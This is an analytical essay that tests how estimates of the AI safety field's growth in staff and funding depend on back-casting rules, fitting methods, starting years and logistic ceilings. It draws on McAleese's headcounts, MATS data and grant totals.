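A high $R^2$ means little for a running total, because a straight line can fit accelerating and slowing growth equally well. The non-technical series speeds up over time, and a straight line fits it with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Reversing the order of its yearly additions produces a series that grows fastest at the beginning and then slows down, but the straight line's $R^2$ is exactly the same.

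King and colleagues recommend fitting the raw, non-cumulative data, which for headcounts means the number of people added each year. These additions should scatter around a constant if growth is linear and rise if it is exponential. The non-technical additions from 2011 to 2025 are 0, 3, 5, 31, 0, 35, 30, 68, 30, 15, 26, 41, 88, 96 and 11.

The fits to the additions assume errors of constant size, because the zeros rule out taking logs. Rising additions beat constant ones by only about 2 AICc points, whereas the exponential beat the line by 15 points on the running totals under the same assumption. For technical staff, the lead shrinks from 26 points on the running totals to about 2 on the additions.

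Most of that comes from 2025. McAleese compiled the list in September 2025, so organisations that opened later in the year are missing. Excluding 2025 brings the evidence for rising additions back up to about 11 points in both series. The case for acceleration up to 2024 is therefore reasonably good, but any case that it continued relies on incomplete data.

This test still uses the constant-size rule, so one large new organisation can make up most of a year's additions. The European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, accounts for more than half of the non-technical additions for 2024.

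### Forecasting years the fit has not used

A more direct check is to leave out the last few years, fit the curves to the rest, and see which best predicts the missing totals. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, part of an online forecasting textbook, recommends a version of this, time-series cross-validation, for models whose likelihoods can't be compared. The table shows forecasts for 2025 from curves fitted only to the totals from 2010 to 2022.

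| | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Non-technical FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2025 list | 604 | 489 |
| Straight line | 319 | 348 |
| Exponential, fitted to logs | 434 | 1,183 |
| Exponential, fitted to raw totals | 717 | 613 |

The exponential fitted to raw totals is the most accurate in both columns. For non-technical staff, it was also within 5% in 2023 and 2024, when the straight line was 22% and 33% too low. The log fit is the least stable. Its forecast is 28% too low for technical staff and more than twice the true figure for non-technical staff, because its growth rate comes largely from the years when the field had a few dozen people at most.

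This favours raw least squares for short-range forecasts, though the test is easier than real forecasting. The back-cast relies on 2025 sizes, which nobody could have known in 2022, so the hidden years influenced the fit.

### The forecast McAleese made in 2022

The 2025 post checks a forecast made in the 2022 post. The old model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and the new list has 604, so McAleese put the error at about 20%. The two numbers do not measure the same thing, but if they did, that error would be respectable for a three-year forecast in a young field.

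Part of the gap already existed in 2022, when the fitted curve gave about 200 researchers but McAleese's own count was 277. If the forecast had started from 277 and used the same 28% growth rate, it would have given 581 for 2025, only 4% short.

The longer list explains at least as much. The 2025 table gives start dates of 2022 or earlier for 21 active technical organisations that are missing from the 2022 technical list. These 21 organisations, which include Constellation, a research centre, and MATS, a training programme, have 151 FTEs in total. Without them the 2025 total is 453, and the forecast of 484 is 7% too high.

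That adjustment removes too many people, because some of the 80 in the 2022 count's "Other" row worked in these places. Adding all 80 back gives 533, which makes the forecast 9% too low. So on roughly the old coverage, the forecast was close, but it could have been either too high or too low.

The 604 itself also depends on definitions. With Glass.ai's broader count of Anthropic's safety staff, reported in Mint, the forecast would be 29% short.

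McAleese made a second forecast in 2022, for the number of technical organisations, which appears much less accurate than the first. It predicted that the number would double from about 20 to 40 by 2029, but the 2025 table already has 66 active ones. Again, most of the error comes from incomplete coverage, since 39 of the organisations in that table existed in 2022, nearly twice as many as McAleese knew of then. Growth from 39 to 66 in three years is 19% a year, still faster than the forecast 14%.

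## How early data and the choice of period change the doubling time

McAleese's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, gives a doubling time of 3.6 years. Other fits to the same list of organisations give doubling times from 1.5 to 4.6 years. Most of that spread comes from how many people the series includes for the early 2010s and which year the fit starts.

### Why the early years matter so much

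Log-linear regression fits the logarithm of the total, so the same miscount has a larger effect in early years, when the field is small. Adding 20 people to a total of 30 raises its natural logarithm by 0.51, about 16 times the increase of 0.03 from adding 20 people to a total of 600.

The position of a year within the period matters as well. Rearranging the slope formula turns it into a weighted sum of the logarithms:

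$$g = \sum_t w_t \ln N_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{t-\bar t}{\sum_s (s-\bar t)^2}$$

For 2010 to 2025, the weight on 2010 is $-7.5/340$, or $-0.022$, which is fifteen times the weight on 2017. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture 20* (2015) points out that a value exactly at the middle of the period would not affect the slope. It adds that a point's leverage, its potential to pull the line towards itself, depends only on its position and not on the quantity measured. So 2010 and 2025 have equal leverage, but McAleese could look up staff pages for 2025 and had to guess the 2010 figure.

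The 2010 total is 50 people, 30 of them at Google DeepMind. Removing only those 30 raises the growth rate from 21% to 24% and cuts the doubling time to 3.3 years. Adding 30 people to the 2025 total instead would raise the rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

However, a wrong guess about Google DeepMind's early staffing would affect several years' totals. If its safety team started in 2016, correcting all six earlier totals raises the growth rate by ten percentage points, to 31% a year, and shortens the doubling time to 2.6 years.

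Measures of research output have the same weakness. In a comment on the 2022 post, McAleese cited an analysis in which the combined number of preprints and Alignment Forum posts rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, or at least 82% a year. But McAleese's table dates the forum to 2018, so one of the two sources barely existed in the starting year.

### Refitting under the other back-casting rule

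The 21% comes from the constant-size rule. Under the linear rule, the same list gives a log-linear rate of 30% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. (The first and last totals alone give 32%, but the fit uses all sixteen.)

McAleese changed the list, the period and the rule between the 2022 and 2025 posts, so the apparent slowdown in growth from 28% to 21% may partly reflect those changes. The table below starts every fit in 2010 and applies both rules to both lists. For 2022, it uses the list of founding years and sizes behind McAleese's original growth curve.

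| List and period | Linear growth | Constant size |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 list, 2010–2022 | 28% a year | 22% a year |
| 2025 list, 2010–2025 | 30% a year | 21% a year |

The rate barely changes down either column but falls by six to nine points across either row. Changing the rule is enough to produce the drop from 28% to 21%, so the drop is not evidence of a slowdown. The exact match with McAleese's 28% is partly luck, since the fit in the 2022 post starts in 2000. A log-linear fit from that year gives 24% under the linear rule and 14% under constant size.

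The linear rule is more believable up to 2020, and the constant-size rule from 2022. Joining their totals for those periods, and leaving out 2021, gives growth of 34% a year, or a doubling time of 2.3 years. The join is crude because the total rises from 80 to 386 in two years, partly because the rule changes. Replacing 386 with McAleese's own 2022 count of 277 still gives 34%. The published 21% is probably too low as an average for 2010 to 2025.

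The choice of data and period also affects comparisons with other fields. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, was growing 30–40% a year, and suggested that technical safety was growing somewhat more slowly. The growth rate of the joined series falls within that range. Showing that safety was falling behind would require counting both fields over the same years with the same rule.

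### Changing the starting year

The choice of period changes the estimated growth rate even with far better data. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) fitted curves to publication counts from four large databases. A single exponential gave growth of 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. When the model allowed separate phases, the doubling time was 24.5 years up to the end of the Napoleonic wars, 12.6 years during the industrial revolution, 18.7 years from 1881 to 1952 and 14.0 years after that.

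The AI safety series covers only sixteen years, but its growth rate varies more. The next table shows log-linear fits to the technical totals, all ending in 2025, with doubling times in brackets.

| Starting year | Constant size | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21% (3.6 years) | 30% (2.7 years) |
| 2016 | 26% (3.0 years) | 37% (2.2 years) |
| 2018 | 30% (2.6 years) | 43% (2.0 years) |
| 2020 | 32% (2.5 years) | 52% (1.7 years) |
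| 2022 | 16% (4.6 years) | 57% (1.5 years) |

With constant size, the rate rises at first as the start year moves later, because the fit leaves out the flat years from 2010 to 2015, when the total went from 50 to 56. The rate halves when the start moves from 2020, just before the burst of new organisations from 2021 to 2023, to 2022, because the later fit misses much of that burst.

With linear growth, the growth rate keeps rising, largely because the list has many young organisations and the formula starts each of them at one person. That assumption did not match the sizes McAleese recorded in 2022. The two rules give opposite results on whether growth has sped up or slowed down, so neither column is enough to establish what has happened since 2023.

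Starting later avoids the worst data but makes the fit more sensitive to the data that remain. With only four yearly totals, the denominator of the slope formula falls from 340 to 5, so raising the 2025 total by 10% would lift the constant-size rate from 16% to 19%. With the full series, the same change would lift it only from 21.1% to 21.3%. A 10% undercount in 2025 is plausible because staff numbers at the large AI companies are uncertain and the list omits organisations that opened after McAleese finished it.

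METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes a good example of how to report this kind of sensitivity. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) gave doubling times for three starting dates and for two versions of its task set:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
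| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR also gave confidence intervals for three of the six figures, such as 107 to 161 days for models since 2023 on the new tasks. The trend since 2023 became steeper partly because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Correcting early values downwards and late ones upwards steepens a headcount curve in the same way. METR had to join old and new data because it did not retest its three earliest models. It labelled the joined trend a hybrid, so readers can see which figure depends on the join.

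### Growth between the 2022 and 2025 counts

Comparing McAleese's two snapshot counts avoids back-casting. Technical staff rose from 277 to 604 in three years, which is 30% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. The whole field rose from 363 to about 1,100, which is 45% a year and a doubling time of 1.9 years. Using the rounded figure of 400 from the 2022 post's summary, instead of the 363 in its tables, lowers the whole field's growth rate to 40% a year.

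These rates partly reflect wider coverage, since the 2025 lists include more of the field. On roughly the old coverage, the 2025 technical total is between 453 and 533, depending on how many people from the old "Other" row are added back. That gives growth of 18% to 24% a year, or a doubling time between 3.2 and 4.2 years.

The 45% for the whole field is much less reliable, because the second non-technical list was much broader than the first. Non-technical staff grew by 78% a year between the two counts, but the constant-size series gives only 18% a year for them and 17% for the whole field. Most of the 45% therefore reflects McAleese's more thorough search rather than people entering AI safety.

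### Putting a range on the doubling time

The usual 95% confidence interval for the constant-size fit is about 17% to 25% growth a year, or a doubling time of 4.3 to 3.1 years. This is much too narrow, because it excludes the 30% growth rate from the same list under the other rule and the 26% rate from starting in 2016. It is also calculated as if each year's error were independent, which King and colleagues showed can make intervals from accumulated data far too narrow.

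McAleese gave a range for each count, and growth between two snapshots can be calculated from either end of the starting range. For technical staff in 2022, the range was 99 to 558. If 558 is right, the field grew by less than 3% a year to reach 604, a rate at which it would take 26 years to double. If 99 is right, it grew by 83% a year and doubled in a little over a year.

If the errors in each row of the list are independent, the narrower range of about 200 to 375 applies. Growth is then between 17% a year, which doubles the total every 4.4 years, and 45% a year, which doubles it every 1.9 years.

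This still treats the 604 as exact. The 2025 post gives no range, so the reader has to supply one. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the margins of error on the logarithms of two counts taken three years apart, and the errors are independent, the margin on the growth rate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{h_1^2+h_2^2}}{3}$$

For 2022, $h_1$ is about 0.31. If it is the same for 2025, the growth rate is 0.26 ± 0.15, which means growth of 12% to 50% a year and a doubling time of 1.7 to 6.2 years. This range accounts only for miscounts within each list. The second list also has wider coverage, so the true rate is more likely to be in the lower half of the range.

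The technical AI safety workforce probably doubled about every two to four years between 2010 and 2025. The estimate isn't more precise mainly because nobody recorded how many people worked on safety at Google DeepMind and a few other places in the early 2010s. A figure such as "3.6 years" should be reported with the rule and period used to calculate it.

### Dropping years, weighting them, or following a fixed panel

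One remedy is to exclude years when the field was too small to count properly, as ecologists sometimes do with animal counts. *Wildlife population trends in protected areas predicted by national socio-economic metrics* excluded zeros at the start and end of each series because the animals were usually present in numbers too low to detect and the zeros had too much influence on the slope.

A minimum count works less well here because the constant-size rule has already inflated the small numbers. Dropping every year below 50 FTEs removes nothing from the constant-size series, which starts at 50. In the linear series, it removes every year before 2018 and raises the growth rate from 30% to 43%. A minimum of 100 FTEs widens the gap between the two growth rates, giving 26% under the constant-size rule and 56% under the linear rule.

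An analyst can also keep all the years but give the small totals less weight. *Count data in biology* describes generalised linear models, which can fit an exponential to counts without taking their logarithms first. The Poisson version assumes that the variance of the errors grows in proportion to the count, whereas log-linear regression in effect assumes that it grows with the square of the count. The Poisson fit is therefore a compromise between the two methods that gave 21% and 25% for the constant-size series, and it gives 24%.

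For the linear series, the Poisson fit gives 38%, so weighting also widens the gap between the rules. This is because it gives more weight to recent years, when the linear rule is at its worst. Both remedies help with random errors in small numbers, but they can't correct a series whose numbers come from the rule itself.

A fixed panel does not need the rules because it follows the same organisations from one count to the next. The eighteen technical organisations used to test the back-casts had 190 FTEs in 2022 and 210 in 2025, by which time three had closed. At that growth rate, about 3% a year, doubling would take two decades. Anthropic and Apart Research together added more FTEs than the panel's net increase, while the other thirteen survivors went from 143 FTEs to 140.

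Almost all of the field's growth came from outside the panel. Organisations that opened after 2022 had 243 FTEs in 2025, 40% of the technical total. Adding them to the panel gives 453 FTEs and growth of 34% a year. This overstates growth somewhat, because some of the new organisations' staff were probably among the 80 people in the "Other" row in 2022 and so were not new to the field.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has a similar problem with its monthly survey of employers, which cannot include a new business until it appears in tax records. According to BLS's *CES Net Birth-Death Model*, the agency makes most of the correction by leaving out businesses that have closed and assuming that their employment followed the same trend as the survivors'. This counts jobs that no longer exist, which roughly offset the jobs at new businesses that the survey misses. BLS estimates the remaining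 difference with a statistical model based on the past five years.

The first step works for the American economy because, as BLS found, the net effect of openings and closures is fairly small and stable, but in AI safety it is neither small nor stable. Ignoring the three closures raises the panel's growth from 3% to 9% a year, which is still too low for the field because new organisations added nearly ten times as many people as the closed ones had. A panel can show whether established groups are still hiring, but estimating the field's growth rate also requires a complete list of new organisations and a record of where their staff worked before.

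## Whether growth is levelling off

A reader saw S-curves in the technical charts of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, but this impression depended on the last data point. McAleese replied that the charts flattened only because it was still September, so the list left out any organisation that would open later in 2025.

Both claims can be tested with the yearly additions behind the charts. The table groups the technical organisations by founding year and uses the sizes McAleese recorded. Growth is the new staff as a share of the previous year's total.

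| Opened in | Organisations | FTEs | Average size | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 20 | 7 | 15% |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 | 12 | 71% |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 9 | 46% |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 14 | 35% |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 6 | 16% |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 24 | 5 | 4% |

The 2025 data cover only about nine months, but that explains only part of the flattening. Excluding the three organisations that closed in 2024, the field started 2025 with 580 technical FTEs. To grow by McAleese's 21% that year, it would have needed 122 more. New organisations added 24 in the first nine months or so, which left 98 to add in the last three. The slowdown also began in 2024, for which the data cover the full year.

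However, the reader's S-curve is also uncertain. More organisations opened in 2024 than in any other year, and the FTEs fell only because the new organisations were small. The fall also depends largely on one organisation, the UK's AI Security Institute, which accounts for 50 of the 136 FTEs in 2023. Without it, the 2023 figure is 86, almost the same as in 2024.

Part of the flattening comes from the closures, which cancel out the new staff in 2025. But one of the organisations counted as closed, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still existed. McAleese's non-technical table lists it from 2024 as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs.

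### Late discoveries and hidden hiring

New organisations take time to get noticed. The 21 technical organisations missing from McAleese's 2022 list had 151 FTEs by 2025, or 42% of the staff at all the surviving organisations of that age. If the 2025 list missed the same share of the staff at organisations opened in 2024, their true total would be about 143 FTEs, higher than for any earlier year. The 2025 search was more thorough, so the share it missed is probably smaller, but a share of 39% would be enough to bring 2024 level with 2023.

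There is some direct evidence that McAleese's data omits recent organisations. In November 2025, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, named six AI security startups in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) as examples of the many that had launched that year. Only one of them is in McAleese's table, which dates it to 2024. Kidd also knew of about 150 organisations promoting AI safety, while McAleese's two tables list 106 different active ones, though Kidd may have been counting more kinds of organisation.

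The constant-size rule makes the slowdown look sharper than it was, because it counts later hires in the year their employer opened. The 2021 and 2022 rows include 51 people whom Anthropic and Apart Research added after the 2022 count.

Spreading those 51 people evenly over 2023 to 2025 raises the 2024 figure from 83 to 100 and the 2023 figure to 153, so the drop between the two years remains.

It is fairer to compare groups of organisations at the same age. If we count Anthropic at its 2022 size and assume that none of the others shrank, the organisations that opened in 2021 had at most about 85 FTEs a year later. Those that opened in 2024 had 83 a year later, so the intake looks steady. If it had grown exponentially at 21% a year, the 2024 group would have had 150.

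Hiring at existing organisations could have kept the total growing in 2025 even with few new ones. Technical organisations that survived from the 2022 count grew by about 9% a year. At that rate, the 580 people already in the field would have grown to 632. Adding the new organisations, scaled up to a full year, gives growth of about 14%. This is a guess based on fifteen organisations, but it is more realistic than the 4% in the table.

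### Why early data say little about a ceiling

An S-curve is hard to recognise before it bends. The logistic curve starts out close to the exponential

$$E(t) = Ke^{r(t-m)}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the initial growth rate and $m$ the midpoint. In terms of $E$, the logistic is

$$N = \frac{E}{1+E/K}$$

and rearranging gives the gap between the two curves as a share of the exponential:

$$\frac{E-N}{E} = \frac{N}{K}$$

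A field at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential, and one at 10% is 10% below. Headcounts with errors of 10% can't be used to estimate the ceiling at that stage. At McAleese's fitted rate of $r = 0.191$, a field at 10% of its ceiling would take about eleven more years to reach the midpoint.

The ceiling $K$ and the midpoint $m$ are also hard to estimate separately. They enter $E$ only through the product $Ke^{-rm}$, so doubling $K$ and moving $m$ later by $\ln 2/r$, which is one doubling time, leaves $E$ unchanged. If two fields have the same $E$ but ceilings of 1,000 and 2,000, the second has 105 people when the first has 100, and no count of AI safety researchers is accurate enough to detect that difference.

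*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme example, a process that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows down. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements contain no information about the ceiling. Early data can indicate the ceiling of a standard logistic only because growth in that formula slows in a particular way from the start. A forecaster who picks the logistic for convenience gets what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

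They also tested the standard logistic where it was the correct model. In each of 500 trials, they took five measurements before the midpoint of a curve with a ceiling of 1, with random errors of typically 0.05, and estimated the ceiling. The average estimate was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average rose to 1.04. Both results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they ruled out any ceiling above 2 in advance.

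Cell biology has the same problem. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) fitted a logistic curve to 22 simulated measurements of a growing ball of cells, all from its first five days. The fit showed that the maximum size was larger than the sizes already observed, but could not put an upper limit on it.

### Fitting a ceiling to the technical staff

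Fitting a logistic to the sixteen constant-size totals by least squares gives a ceiling of about 1,240 technical FTEs, with the midpoint between 2024 and 2025. This may be a result of fitting the curve too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that such early fits tend to put the midpoint near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level, which here is 1,208 FTEs (twice 604).

The fit also changes a lot when a single total changes:

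| Technical FTEs in 2025 | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 544 (10% lower) | 920 |
| 604 (as published) | 1,240 |
| 664 (10% higher) | 1,750 |
| 740 (23% higher) | several thousand |

The last row uses the total the field would have if the 2025 list were as incomplete as the 2022 one. With that total, the logistic fits hardly any better than an exponential. Even with the published total, the two curves' AICc values are within a point of each other when both assume errors of constant size. Fitting the logistic to the logarithms of the totals makes its ceiling infinite, which turns the curve into an exponential.

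By the usual 95% criterion, the ceiling could be anything from about 740 people upwards. Even that lower limit is uncertain, because the calculation treats each year's error as independent. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting such results with an index, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end. An index of 1 means that the upper end is ten times the lower one. For the AI safety ceiling, the index is infinite because the interval has no upper limit. In the paper's simulations of epidemic growth, the index generally fell as the data covered a longer period.

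Using only recent years gives a much lower ceiling. On a logistic curve, percentage growth falls in a straight line as headcount rises, so extending the growth rates from 2021 to 2025 down to zero gives a ceiling of about 630. Leaving out 2025 gives 620, so the unfinished year doesn't cause the S-shape. But a ceiling of 630 would mean that the field had 96% of its maximum headcount in September 2025, which is hard to believe when its employers were still hiring. More likely, the constant-size rule overestimates the headcount in 2021 and 2022.

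Theodore Modis, a forecaster who estimated in 2007 that he had fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves to real data, reported the same kind of bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He wrote that every fitting program tends to flatten the curve as early and as low as possible. His remedy was to fit the data several times with different weights and keep the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

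There is a published rule of thumb for when a fitted ceiling is trustworthy. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. If the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.)

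Whether the technical series meets the first condition depends on the fitted ceiling, which is the number in doubt. The series seems to meet it if the ceiling is 1,240, as fitted, because 604 is 49% of that. If the true ceiling is 5,000, the data cover only about an eighth of the curve. The series fails the accuracy condition, because the constant-size total for 2020 is three times what Vox reported that year.

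### A slowdown need not end in a plateau

Epidemiologists faced this question in early 2020, when they wanted to know whether a bend in the curve of COVID-19 cases meant that the peak was near. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spanish data up to 29 March. The model gave a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak, and a 74% chance that they would slow the epidemic without stopping its growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, possibly in part because Spain imposed a stricter lockdown on 30 March.

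In this model, the curve bends whether or not lockdown brings the epidemic under control. If lockdown fails, exponential growth continues at a slower rate, and during the change the epidemic looks much like one that is about to stop. Even when Castro and colleagues generated perfect data from an epidemic that would not come under control, the fit gave a 3% chance that it would. They also pointed out that a logistic curve cannot represent growth that slows but never stops, so fitting one assumes that growth will end.

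AI safety could be going through a similar change. In the constant-size series, the field grew 35% to 71% a year from 2021 to 2023. If growth then settled at 15% or 20% a year, the chart would bend in the same way, but the field would keep doubling every four or five years.

Science as a whole has been through several such changes. Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the study of scientific growth, thought science grew exponentially because "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". In 1963 he argued that this could not last, and that growth would follow an S-curve towards an upper limit. His argument is plausible because the supply of researchers and money is finite, and *Growth rates of modern science* considers limited growth more plausible than unlimited growth.

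The data up to 2018 do not show the limit. The study compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which, like AICc, is lower for better models. For all publications, a single logistic scored 2,206, a single exponential 2,019, and four exponential phases with different growth rates −550. In the physical and technical sciences, the single logistic scored better than the single exponential (3,331 versus 3,346), but five phases scored 12.

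A logistic can fit better than a single exponential because the growth rate has changed, even if there is no sign of a ceiling. This is a good reason to be careful with a sixteen-year series from a field that has grown in bursts. The comparison with science is limited, because science had centuries to spread into new countries and subjects and never consisted of a few hundred people relying on a few funders.

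### What could set a ceiling

Modis thought that a forecaster should expect an S-curve only when something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. AI safety researchers arguably multiply by training and recruiting others. The limited resource could be money, people who want to do the work, or the capacity of organisations to train and employ them.

A shortage of willing people seems unlikely. Kidd (*Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, September 2025) reported that applications to MATS were rising by 70% a year and asked whether AI safety was growing at that rate. Two days later, Kidd added that applications to BlueDot Impact, another training programme, were multiplying by 4.7 each year.

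Kidd reported in a November post that applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from would-be fellows by 1.8, while "deployed research talent" was growing by only 1.25. (An earlier version of the post gave 1.5 for mentors.) The table shows what these rates would mean if they continued for three years.

| Measure | Yearly multiple | After three years |
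|---|---|---|
| BlueDot applications | 4.7 | 104 times |
| MATS mentor applications | 2.2 | 11 times |
| MATS fellow applications | 1.8 | 5.8 times |
| Deployed research talent | 1.25 | 2.0 times |

Applications measure interest. One person can apply to several programmes and reapply the next year, and many applicants never work in the field. Some may mainly want a job in machine learning. A commenter on Kidd's post argued that MATS draws many of its applicants because it leads to prestigious, highly paid industry jobs. Placements are much closer to a headcount because they measure how many people the field can train, supervise and pay.

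The growth factor of 1.25 means growth of 25% a year and a doubling time of 3.1 years, in the middle of the two-to-four-year range that the headcounts support. But the two estimates may not be independent, because McAleese thanked Kidd for sharing data on AI safety organisations.

In a reply to a comment, Kidd said that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. If the programme had stayed the same size, applications would have had to almost double every year to produce that fall. It grew, so they would have had to rise even faster. The 70% and 80% growth rates are therefore either rough or for a different period.

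A shortage of mentors is not obviously limiting growth either. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Some of those it turned away may have been unsuitable, but many more researchers offered to supervise than the programme accepted.

Kidd blamed the gap partly on funders, who had sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organisations. An influential 2022 memo had argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd said the leading AI companies were meanwhile doubling or tripling in size each year. He proposed adding founders and training programmes to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, the field would become six times larger in that time.

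Commenters disagreed about whether this is the real constraint. One said the field could easily grow if growth were all that mattered, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large employers could hire a great many people. The same commenter thought the quality of MATS participants had fallen with each recent cohort. Kidd replied that their measured technical ability had consistently risen, and that the programme had moved from theoretical towards experimental work.

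Other comments on the post suggest reasons a field might struggle to absorb people quickly. One is that newcomers need time to learn a field's ideas before they can pass them on. Another is that the early MATS cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and the supply of such people shrank as the programme grew.

If that is right, early growth may be a poor guide to later growth. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about new technologies. If early adopters behave differently from everyone else, data on them show nothing about where adoption will level off.

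Recruiting someone also doesn't guarantee they will end up in AI safety. A commenter who helped MIRI recruit between 2018 and 2020 said the participant they most clearly influenced became interested in AI and, a few months later, left their job to work on making OpenAI's models more capable.

These limits would not all produce a ceiling. If training capacity grows by 25% a year because each group of researchers trains the next, the field keeps growing exponentially, only more slowly than applications do. If capacity is fixed at $I$ new people a year and a share $q$ of the field leaves each year, the headcount follows

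$$\frac{dN}{dt} = I - qN$$

and levels off at $I/q$. This curve slows from the start, so it isn't an S-curve, but it does have a ceiling. New organisations brought in about 110 technical FTEs a year from 2021 to 2024. If intake stayed at 110 and 10% of staff left each year, the field would stop at 1,100. If 4% left, it would stop at 2,750. Nobody has published a leaving rate. The three closures took away about 4% of the technical total, but some of those people probably moved to other safety jobs.

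There is little evidence from 2026. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January interview with Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution, put the number of MATS alumni at 446, about three quarters of McAleese's technical total of 604. Not all of them work in the field, but that many alumni from one programme is hard to reconcile with a field that had stopped growing at 604. The podcast also described AI safety as hard to break into, even though many organisations were hiring.

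A new count using McAleese's definitions would help show whether growth is levelling off, but not immediately. For 2026, the logistic with a ceiling of 1,240 gives about 760 technical FTEs, and the exponential fitted to the same raw totals gives 850. That gap is no larger than the likely error in a headcount. By 2028 the forecasts are 930 and 1,320, so even a rough count could suggest which curve fits better.

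## Fitting curves to AI safety funding

The available totals for AI safety funding are hard to compare because they cover different donors and different kinds of spending, even though funders' grant records should make money easier to count than people. The totals have also risen so fast since 2024 that adding one more year of data can double the slope of a fitted line.

### Joining the yearly totals

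The table joins the best available figures into one series, in the dollars of each year.

| Year | Millions of dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Spending by organisations working on existential risk from AI |
| 2015 | 3.3 | Same |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Same |
| 2017 | 9.1 | Same, but a forecast from early in the year |
| 2019 | 40 | Funding from donors in the effective altruism movement |
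| 2023 | 80 | AI safety grants from three funds |
| 2024 | 168 | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | 351 | Same |
| 2026 | over 1,000 | Same, but a plan |

The 2019 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). It is mostly an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, plus a guess for smaller donors. The 2023 figure adds up $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. These amounts overlap slightly because Open Philanthropy also funds the Long-Term Future Fund.

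Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. The last three figures are from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and leave out every other donor.

A log-linear fit to the funding series up to 2025 gives growth of 55% a year, or a doubling time of 1.6 years. That is shorter than the two to four years estimated for the technical workforce, but the funding estimate is unreliable because the definition of funding changes three times within the series.

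The first change is that the 2014–2017 figures count money when organisations spent it, whereas the later ones mostly count it when a donor awarded or promised it. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) describes Elon Musk's 2015 gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. That is three times what the whole field spent that year. The spending series assumes that the institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

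The same problem affects the latest figures. If Coefficient Giving paid out every grant evenly over three years, starting in the year of the award, its grantees would receive about $506 million in 2026 from the commitments in the table, half the headline figure. If commitments grew exponentially at a steady rate, the delay would lower every total by the same proportion and would not change the growth rate. But when commitments suddenly triple, payments take years to catch up.

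The series omits company spending after 2017. One way to estimate it is to multiply the size of each company's safety team by twice the typical salary, to cover overheads. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, this gave about $32 million a year around 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on who counts as safety staff. At $600,000 per employee, the rate used for OpenAI and Anthropic, the 373 people Glass.ai identified at four companies would cost $224 million a year.

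Government budgets are also missing. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, more than the three funds gave that year. But the money covered more than one year, and much of it was for work that private donors would not call AI safety. Adding government programmes can also count the same money twice. For example, the US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

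### Grants that appear late or under another label

A longer series from one funder would avoid most of these problems. Open Philanthropy published a database of its grants, but it is always incomplete for recent years. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) initially found that giving across the effective altruism movement had declined steadily since 2022. Readers pointed to unpublished grants and to donors the post had missed. One thought the database might lack as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. With the extra data the decline disappeared, and the author withdrew the conclusion but warned that the new totals were no longer comparable with earlier years.

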